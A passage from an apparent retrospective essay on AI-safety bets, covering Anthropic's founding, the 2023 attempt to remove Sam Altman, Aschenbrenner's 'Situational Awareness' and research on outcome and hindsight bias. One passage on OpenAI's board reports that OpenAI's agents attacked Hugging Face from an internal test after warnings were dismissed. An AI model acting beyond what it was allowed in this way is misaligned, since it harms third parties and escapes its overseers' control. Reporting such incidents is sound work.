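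Suppose the founding of Anthropic brought AGI forward by a year, which adds about 1 percentage point of risk at the invented rate used earlier. Suppose also that if Anthropic slows down at the decisive moment and others follow, it removes 5 points. The founding then lowers risk overall only if the chance of that happening is above 20 percent. Under the new policy, Anthropic needs a significant lead before it would pause. If it has a 30 percent chance of holding such a lead and a 50 percent chance of using it well, the combined chance is 15 percent and the founding has raised risk by 0.25 points. If the chance of holding the lead is 50 percent, the combined chance is 25 percent and the founding has lowered risk by 0.25 points. Useful research or regulation along the way would lower the 20 percent threshold.

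Waiting to pause may be sensible. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk whom Ngo quotes, argues that a pause will do much more good near the end, and that a voluntary pause too early could use up the opportunity. Ngo distrusts this kind of reasoning and compares it to that of an investor who admits that the market is in a bubble but promises to stay in while prices rise and sell before they fall. In both cases, the problem is that everyone else is planning around the same moment, and staying in makes the bubble bigger.

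Ngo also complained in August 2026 that no employee had publicly resigned over Anthropic's decision to push the frontier. One did the next month. Marks expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic said in September that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

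## The attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 90 percent of the staff threatened to leave, and under that pressure the board agreed late the following Tuesday to take him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Two of them, Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had close ties to the AI safety community, so many people remember the episode as a safety effort that removed the last check on Altman.

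### Whether safety was the reason

OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement contained no examples and no accusation that he had neglected safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive that Sunday, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

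The law firm WilmerHale later investigated, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. But OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the full report. The two directors who oversaw the investigation had also joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

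Toner gave safety a larger role when she described the dismissal on a podcast in May 2024. *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* quotes her as saying that Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied outright. She said that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman did not tell the directors he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, and that he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. That month, she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety rules. Toner testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that a "pattern of behavior" had led to the dismissal, Robertson and Lopatto reported in The Verge.

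Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the fourth director, was mainly worried about how Altman ran the company. He wrote a 52-page memo for Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In a section about safety, he claimed that Altman had misled Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about a colleague's view of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. But he admitted under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had not spoken to the colleague and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

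These accounts are mostly compatible. The directors thought they could not rely on what Altman told them, not that OpenAI was about to release something catastrophic. A part-time board that cannot rely on its chief executive has little chance of noticing a dangerous project in time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* that one of Toner's accusations alone would have required action. She said that after she published a research paper, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. But any company's directors might dismiss a chief executive for lying to them. This dismissal was a safety effort only in that some of the directors wanted an honest chief executive partly for safety's sake.

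### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors planned the dismissal in secret. In the interview described in *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said that if Altman had suspected anything, he would "pull out all the stops" to prevent it. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He testified that he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors had left during 2023, so four votes out of six were enough.

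The board told Murati the night before that she would become interim chief executive. It told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement, although Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. The directors had the legal right to remove Altman without consulting anyone, but they had not considered how much the company depended on people who had no obligation to support them.

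The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chair but announced that he would stay at the company. It told the public that it expected a "seamless transition". Brockman resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three others also left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Over the weekend, staff and investors demanded an explanation, and the directors gave them almost nothing beyond the original statement. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled that she put it even more directly. Her answer was a defensible reading of OpenAI's charter, since the nonprofit existed to make AGI go well for humanity, not to preserve a company. But it gave the executives nothing to tell the hundreds of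 people they had to keep from resigning.

That weekend, the board talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know who had made the first approach. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei on a call, excited but worried about practical obstacles, and said the talks ended very soon after they began. He was very unhappy about the idea and thought that, of the other directors, Toner supported it most. Toner denied this. In the statement that the Marketing AI Institute reproduces, she wrote that she had not arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong to say the other directors had favoured a merger.

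A merger with Anthropic had some basis in OpenAI's charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first. It would also have removed one competitor. But the directors could offer Anthropic only legal control of OpenAI, and by then many of the people who made the company valuable were preparing to follow Altman. The talks also made the directors look partisan. OpenAI's lawyer later questioned Sutskever about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, and Toner's paper, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever had considered the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI and had told Altman at one point that he supported removing Toner.

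Murati turned against the board within two days. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and in 2026 she testified that Altman said opposite things to different people and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Yet as interim chief executive she moved to rehire him (Fortune, 2023). She could have believed the memo and still thought that OpenAI would collapse without him. Her support might have swayed the staff, but the directors had not made sure that she would stand by their decision. They replaced her with Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, whom few employees knew.

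Microsoft responded that night by offering Altman and Brockman a new AI laboratory to run. On Monday the staff published a letter calling on the whole board to resign and reinstate both men. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, warning that they might leave for the new laboratory, where Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

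With no staff, the board would have controlled very little. It agreed late on Tuesday to reinstate Altman, and OpenAI published the terms eight days later. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, the economist Larry Summers joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. Altman and Brockman did not return to the board immediately, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. These were real concessions, but nobody from the safety community kept a vote on the board.

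### What the crisis changed

The crisis directly caused the change of directors. When WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board along with three new members, all of whom had led or advised large organisations. OpenAI also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

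The crisis only partly explains why OpenAI lost safety staff. In July 2023 OpenAI had created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling systems much smarter than people, and had promised it 20 percent of its computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for "quite some time", that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company.

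ChatGPT had already put computing power in high demand, so the team would probably have had to fight for it even if the board had done nothing. But after November it had to do so without Sutskever on the board, and his relations with Altman probably did not help. The team probably ended sooner because of the crisis. Other departures in 2024, such as those of the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, are harder to attribute to it. Some of the people who left continued their safety work elsewhere, so the field lost less than OpenAI did.

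Two of OpenAI's former leaders also started AI companies. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI that September. If the crisis made either of them leave sooner, it added a competitor.

OpenAI's commercial direction was set long before the crisis. The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI played recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that its leaders had thought they needed huge outside investment. Another chief executive would have faced the same costs and might well have proposed something like the 2025 restructuring. The crisis had more effect on who could object to such a plan than on whether one would be proposed.

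### What else the directors could have done

If the directors had not fired Altman, Toner and McCauley would have kept their votes, at least for a while. But if Altman had then pushed Toner out, the majority against him would have shrunk from 4–2 to 3–2, and adding one ally of his to the board would have produced a tie. Sutskever had earlier supported removing Toner, so her removal was possible.

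Suppose, using invented numbers, that a board with an honest chief executive has 10 points of influence over safety, a board that he misleads has 3, and a board he helped to choose has 1. If a dismissal succeeds with probability p, its expected value is 10p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 9p. That exceeds the 3 points from doing nothing if p is above about 22 percent. If Toner would soon have lost her seat anyway, so that doing nothing was worth only 2 points, the threshold falls to 11 percent. A dismissal that was likely to fail could therefore still have been a better gamble than doing nothing. Better preparation would have improved the gamble, since raising p from 20 to 40 percent raises the expected value from 2.8 to 4.6.

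The directors could have prepared much better without warning Altman. In his memo, Sutskever suggested several people the board might talk to, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. He did not check Murati's stories with the people they concerned, because he "fully believed" her, and has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale agreed that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

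Secrecy explains why the directors told so few people before Friday, but not why they still had no convincing public account on Monday. They may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, but a few of the examples that Toner gave six months later would have shown employees that the complaint had substance. Having a permanent successor ready and a promise of public support from Murati would also have helped. None of this would have changed Microsoft's interests or the staff's, so Altman might have returned anyway. But the directors would have negotiated from a stronger position, and one of the safety-minded members might have kept a seat.

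The directors could also have kept Altman in place, commissioned an outside investigation and published its findings. Employees would have had much less reason to leave, and if Altman had obstructed the investigators, the directors would have had a clearer reason to dismiss him. WilmerHale's later investigation took three months, which would have been long enough for Altman to organise against his critics. But four directors could have blocked any new appointments to the board as long as they stuck together. This looks like the best option for a board whose complaint was that it could not get reliable information. Its weakness was that it depended on Sutskever, who changed sides within three days of the actual dismissal.

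### What they could have foreseen

Employees were waiting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and dismissing Altman put that money at risk. The independent directors held no shares, which protected their judgement but may have made it easier to overlook how much the staff stood to lose. Sutskever did own shares, yet he testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Employees also signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman and anger at the lack of an explanation. But the directors could have anticipated the financial motive without knowing how employees felt, because newspapers had reported on the planned sale weeks before.

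Microsoft's power was equally visible. It supplied OpenAI's computers, had rights to much of its technology, and could afford to hire everyone. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that it would offer to do so within three days, but the directors could have asked what would happen if Altman raised money for a new company and invited his colleagues to join him. That is an ordinary risk when a board dismisses a popular founder. By Saturday evening, at least one outside observer worried that Altman would either start a less careful laboratory or return and remove the safety-minded directors, though at that point the observer still thought the dismissal was a good bet.

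The crisis usefully showed, in less than a week, that OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. For years, people who trusted OpenAI had pointed to the nonprofit board's power to overrule investors. Toner and McCauley concluded that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure from profits, and called for governments to regulate them. Others could have reached this conclusion from the contracts and the share sale, but a public failure was much harder to ignore. Still, much was lost if the same directors could otherwise have used their votes later, when OpenAI's systems were more dangerous.

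Because the directors explained so little about Altman's dismissal, many people saw it as an attempt by effective altruists to stop AI progress. Neither WilmerHale's findings nor Toner's account supports that view. This perception probably made it harder for safety-minded people to win the trust of other companies' boards, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### The board's powers in 2026

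The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has considerable formal power. It appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company, who must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to a model or halt its release. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, explains that OpenAI accepted these terms when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring.

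Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for two delays without meeting resistance, and had caused others by requesting more information. In June 2024, by contrast, Altman himself led OpenAI's new safety committee, according to Peters in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*.

But the Foundation's board overlaps almost completely with the board it is supposed to supervise, and Altman sits on both. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Employees had linked suspicious activity to a security test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents attacked from an internal test, so the power to halt a release would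 have done little unless somebody had also told the committee in time. Inside Philanthropy notes that only D'Angelo remains of the directors who dismissed Altman, and he sits on this committee.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's early work on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

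Christiano had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had never mentioned it publicly, so someone in the discussion asked whether he would speak out if the board failed. He gave a detailed explanation, which the questioner found reasonable, and said he owned no shares in OpenAI. The question was a fair one for a new director, because the directors' silence in 2023 had hurt them badly.

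## "Situational Awareness" and AGI as a national prize

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?* says he was dismissed over an alleged leak, which he disputes. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a document about safety research.

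Two months later he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page series of essays dedicated to Sutskever. *Situational Awareness* warned that nobody knew how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and that failure could easily be catastrophic. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build such systems before China did, through a government project. Critics say he turned a warning about AI into a reason for two nuclear powers to race.

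### The forecast and the security warning

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that developers were increasing the computing power behind their largest models about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were worth another threefold. Together, these gains came to about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He thought four years of progress had taken models from a preschooler's level (GPT-2) to a bright high-school student's (GPT-4), and that four more could bring a similar jump. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* he expected chatbots to become agents that could replace remote workers. Hundreds of millions of these agents could then automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

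The trend in computing power was well supported, but the comparison with schoolchildren was much less so, because scaling laws do not predict skills. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kannegieter (2024) argued that the assumptions behind the 2027 date needed more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner's warning about security did not depend on that date. In *Lock Down the Labs* he complained that thousands of people, almost none of them subject to background checks, had access to the laboratories' most important secrets. He estimated that American export controls tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories, but that stolen algorithms could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He accepted that strict security might slow American research by 10 percent, but thought protecting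 the results was worth the delay.

### How the warning became a case for speed

*The Free World Must Prevail* makes the case for a race. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, and might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. He also expected that safety would sometimes require slowing down, perhaps for six months during the most dangerous period. A country two years ahead could do that and keep its lead, but one two months ahead could not, so he concluded that America needed a large lead for safety. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he rejected a pause and called for a rapid expansion of electricity production to power American data centres.

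However, a country can increase its lead in more than one way, and some ways leave everyone less time to prepare. The invented figures below show the number of months until each country builds superintelligence.

| Situation | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| America speeds up, China does not react | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| America speeds up, China reacts | 18 | 24 | 6 |
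| America works 10 percent slower but stops theft | 27 | 42 | 15 |

Better security lengthens the US lead over China and also delays superintelligence. Building faster lengthens the lead only if China does not speed up by as much. Aschenbrenner's case for safety therefore supports his security proposals much better than his call to build faster.

It also assumes that America would use its lead to slow down. Dario Amodei had made a similar argument for building GPT-3 quickly, and OpenAI began selling access to the model soon after announcing it. Aschenbrenner did not trust the companies to do better. In *IV. The Project* he wrote that their special governance structures had "collapsed the first time they were tested", an apparent reference to OpenAI's board. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the labs would "voluntarily" merge into a government effort, possibly as contractors, like Boeing.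 But a government that has just spent trillions of dollars to beat China may find it even harder than the companies would to stop for six months.

### Objections and his defence

The most important objection appeared on LessWrong soon after publication. A commenter thought many of Aschenbrenner's observations were correct, but feared that such forecasts make what they describe more likely, in this case existential catastrophe. If American officials believe China is about to race, they will start racing, and China will see them do it.

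Aschenbrenner's account of China makes this more plausible. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party probably did not yet take AGI fully seriously, and he called this the "saving grace" for American security. He expected the party to notice anyway once AI companies were earning enormous revenues, but a public American crash programme could have alerted it sooner.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* examines the premise that AI could give one superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take over the world. If no such advantage is possible, a country can survive coming second, so it has much less reason to cut corners. If one is possible, the country that is behind has a strong reason to attack before it loses.

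Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, developed that last point in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes that rivals will accept permanent defeat instead of trying to prevent it. They expected a threatened state to begin with spying and cyberattacks on the leading project and, if necessary, to bomb its data centres. They called the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and thought governments could use it to deter one another from making a sudden bid for dominance. Deterrence requires each side to know roughly how close the other is to dominance, which secret research makes difficult. They still accepted competition and wanted America to make more of its own chips.

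Aschenbrenner had seen the same danger. In a footnote he predicted a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy pulled too far ahead. He believed America should win clearly and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for safety rules. But China would have the most reason to attack while America was pulling ahead.

His main defence was that he was describing what would happen, whether anyone liked it or not. He compared AI with Covid in early 2020, when governments did almost nothing for weeks and then shut down whole countries. If the government was going to take over in a panic, he thought, it had better start early and secure the laboratories first. This is a reasonable argument for preparation. But he also wrote that the United States "must win" and that a government project was the only sane option, so he was recommending the project as well as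 predicting it.

He took many of his examples from the Manhattan Project, especially from Leo Szilard. In November 1944, Allied investigators concluded from captured documents that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Szilard had good reason to fear a German bomb, but the project his warning helped start continued after that threat was gone.

### Readers in Washington

The essay spread quickly among people who work on AI. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a useful synthesis of conversations in Silicon Valley but warned readers about its speculation and the author's investments in AI. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* reports that it gained traction with policymakers in Washington.

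Named officials who changed a policy because of "Situational Awareness" are much harder to find. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the essay alongside a post by Ivanka Trump and a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Ivanka Trump had been an adviser in her father's first White House, but she held no office in 2024.

The commission's report looks like the strongest evidence of the essay's influence. On 19 November 2024, five months after the essay, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission also wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts, according to the LessWrong post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style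 AI initiative*. This resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of using the laboratories as defence contractors.

But there seems to be no public evidence that the commissioners took the idea from him. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common, and Altman had used it when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015. The commission exists to study competition with China, so it was likely to see AGI as part of that competition. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, argued that countries that exploit rapid technological change first have often shifted the balance of power, which does not depend on a forecast of AGI by 2027. Axios (2025), which interviewed two other commissioners, found a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China.

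Similar language elsewhere is equally weak evidence. Anthropic has since argued that democracies must lead in AI, and Phillips-Robins et al. wrote in a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper that the "free world" can still win. But Amodei reportedly wanted a larger lead over China when he was building GPT-3, about four years before Aschenbrenner's essay.

### The investment fund

Aschenbrenner's influence on investors is easier to document. He launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, in 2024. It began with $100 million, according to Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’*, and IBTimes UK lists Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, among its early backers. The fund bought shares in companies that supply chips, memory, cloud computing and power for AI, and private stakes in Anthropic and the chip start-up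 MatX. The Straits Times reports that it gained 270 percent after fees in the first five months of 2026. Some investors copied its trades.

In July 2026 AI shares fell sharply. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports that Aschenbrenner's fund had used leverage of up to 400 percent. If that means $4 of shares for every $1 of investors' money, a 25 percent fall would wipe out all of that money. As lenders demanded repayment, Aschenbrenner sold most of the fund's listed shares to a rival, Citadel, at a discount. Son puts the fund's assets at $45 billion at their peak and about $10 billion afterwards, while Entrepreneur gives $30 billion and $8 billion. The collapse shows that he borrowed too much, but it is weak evidence about whether he is right about AGI.

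Within a week Aschenbrenner had made a new $400 million bet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*. *What just happened?* describes the bet as an attempt to break a bottleneck in chip production, and as an example of people in AI safety choosing the investments that speed AI up most.

That charge fits this investment better than most of the fund's trades. When a fund buys existing shares from another investor, the company receives nothing directly, although a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. A start-up can spend new investment immediately. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026. The $400 million investment is less than 0.06 percent of that, but it could have a disproportionate effect if it removes a constraint that holds back everyone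 else.

The fund also gave Aschenbrenner a financial interest in the buildout he had recommended. He did not hide this, and mentioned in the essay that he had made a large, leveraged bet on Nvidia in early 2023, so his investments had matched his published views for some time.

### The forecasts so far

Aschenbrenner predicted the industrial boom very well. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 gigawatt in 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts. He also expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide that year. The four companies' planned spending alone exceeds this, though not all of it is on AI.

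His next forecast, 10 gigawatts by 2028, looks too high. It would require doubling about every seven months, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would rise from 946 megawatts to about 5 gigawatts by September 2028. He was also early on revenue, suggesting that a large technology company might reach $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's was above $40 billion.

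It is too soon to judge the forecast in "Situational Awareness" of AGI in 2027. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close enough to 2027 that the forecast can't be dismissed as fantasy.

Aschenbrenner was partly right about China. He warned against assuming that export controls had put China out of the race, and Chinese companies now make some of the strongest models that anyone can download. In September 2026 Xiaomi said that its newest model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. But he expected China to catch up through a huge state effort and stolen secrets, whereas these models came from competing companies, and much of their work is public. Successful espionage stays secret, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say whether the leak he predicted by June 2026 took place.

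Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries agreed to talk but set no limits, so Aschenbrenner has not yet been proved wrong about a treaty. But he had expected China to negotiate only once it knew it would lose, and the talks began while its companies were still competing hard.

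### How much one essay could add

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, twenty months before Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness." He praised the controls. Officials in both countries already treated AI as a matter of national power, so the essay could have strengthened their rivalry but not started it.

Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the essay tipped the commission towards its recommendation, and a 5 percent chance that the recommendation leads to a crash programme, which would bring AGI forward by a year. The expected acceleration is 0.2 × 0.05 × 52 weeks, or about half a week. At the invented rate used for earlier cases, 0.02 percentage points of risk a week, that adds about 0.01 points. All these numbers are guesses, but the first two would have to be far higher for this route to matter as much as the launch of ChatGPT.

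Even a small improvement in security could outweigh that, but the essay's contribution here is also uncertain. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* credits Aschenbrenner with warning that the laboratories were far from able to resist a determined state, but his chapter relied on an earlier report by the research organisation RAND. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a task force of about 40 people who want American laboratories to be capable of the highest level of protection within three years, though nobody has shown that the essay led to this effort.

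The calculation leaves out the harm critics feared most, which was that Americans who came to see AGI as a prize would stop trying to cooperate with China. The September talks suggest the essay did not make cooperation impossible, but they don't show whether the two governments would have started talking sooner if influential people had not spent two years calling AI a race.

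## Why outcomes are poor evidence about past decisions

Many of the harshest criticisms of these eight bets came after alarming events such as ChatGPT's launch, Altman's return to OpenAI or the attack on Hugging Face. By then, the critics knew things the people who made the bets could not have known. Psychologists have measured how knowing the outcome distorts judgement, and people find it hard to correct for this even when they try.

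### The same decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart trouble could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated his doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average when told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told the man died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

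Across all the matched cases, a good ending raised the rating by 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated decisions higher when they ended well.

Baron and Hershey also used gambles, which leave less doubt about what the decider knew. In one, a man can take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings of the choice to take the $200 also depended on the outcome, at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off. Someone who decides against founding an AI laboratory could likewise look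 wise or timid depending on what other people's laboratories go on to do.

The last experiment used 111 students from a course on decision making. They read about a classmate who drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck for a second draw. Each red card won $20. A red first card was a reason to stay with the unknown deck, so switching made more sense after a loss. But when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

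Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the effect again in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. That gap is about 1.1 standard deviations, up from roughly 0.5 in 1988, but the two figures are hard to compare because the design changed. Most of these participants thought outcomes should count, but the 44 who disagreed still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

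Those participants had a point in some circumstances. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is evidence of a bad decision if the judge does not know what the decider knew, as is often true of outsiders judging AI companies and their funders. But a single result is weak evidence. Suppose that well-judged bets succeed 60 percent of the time and badly judged ones 40 percent. Someone who starts at 50 percent should still give a failed bet a 40 percent chance of having been well judged. If a decider's bets were either all well judged or all badly judged, five independent failures would lower the chance that they were well judged to about 12 percent. The AI cases are far from independent, since OpenAI plays a part in nearly all of them.

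### Events that look obvious afterwards

Outcome bias affects how people rate a decision even when they know the odds, while hindsight bias changes what they think the odds were. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) reports an experiment in which students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students estimated the chances of four possible endings without knowing which had happened. Others first read that one of the four was the true ending, though in most cases this was false.

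Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, the reported outcome seemed more likely to people who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Students' beliefs about the ending also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who were given no ending rated its importance at 4.28 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.78 for those who believed the British had won and 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, an old warning about OpenAI may seem far more striking to someone reading it today than it would have to a careful reader in 2015.

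Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. The average distortion was still 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess the answers of people who really did not know, the average distortion was 8.7 points. In a related study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Oliver Habryka was therefore right to warn that he might be misremembering his early argument with Paul Christiano about RLHF.

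Replications of hindsight bias have had more mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's study. In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues tested 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues concluded in the preprint *Hindsight Bias* (2025) that the original result was hard to replicate. Both failed replications also examined symptoms of depression, so they may come from the same line of work and may not be independent tests.

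Two failures do not outweigh the rest of the evidence, but they are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact numbers. Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on hindsight bias and cited examples from labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnosis.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the bias as a form of overconfidence, because people who see no surprises in the past will not expect many in the future. A critic who thinks the mistakes of 2015 were obvious may also expect to notice the mistakes of 2026 in time.

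### Two verdicts on one grant

Opinions of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI changed within months. Around July 2023, Ryan Greenblatt ranked it as probably the funder's best grant. That November, after the board fired Altman, someone on the same forum page reported a "sense of doom" about "this decision". The commenter saw a substantial chance that it was a "really major blunder" and some chance that it was one of the best decisions of all time.

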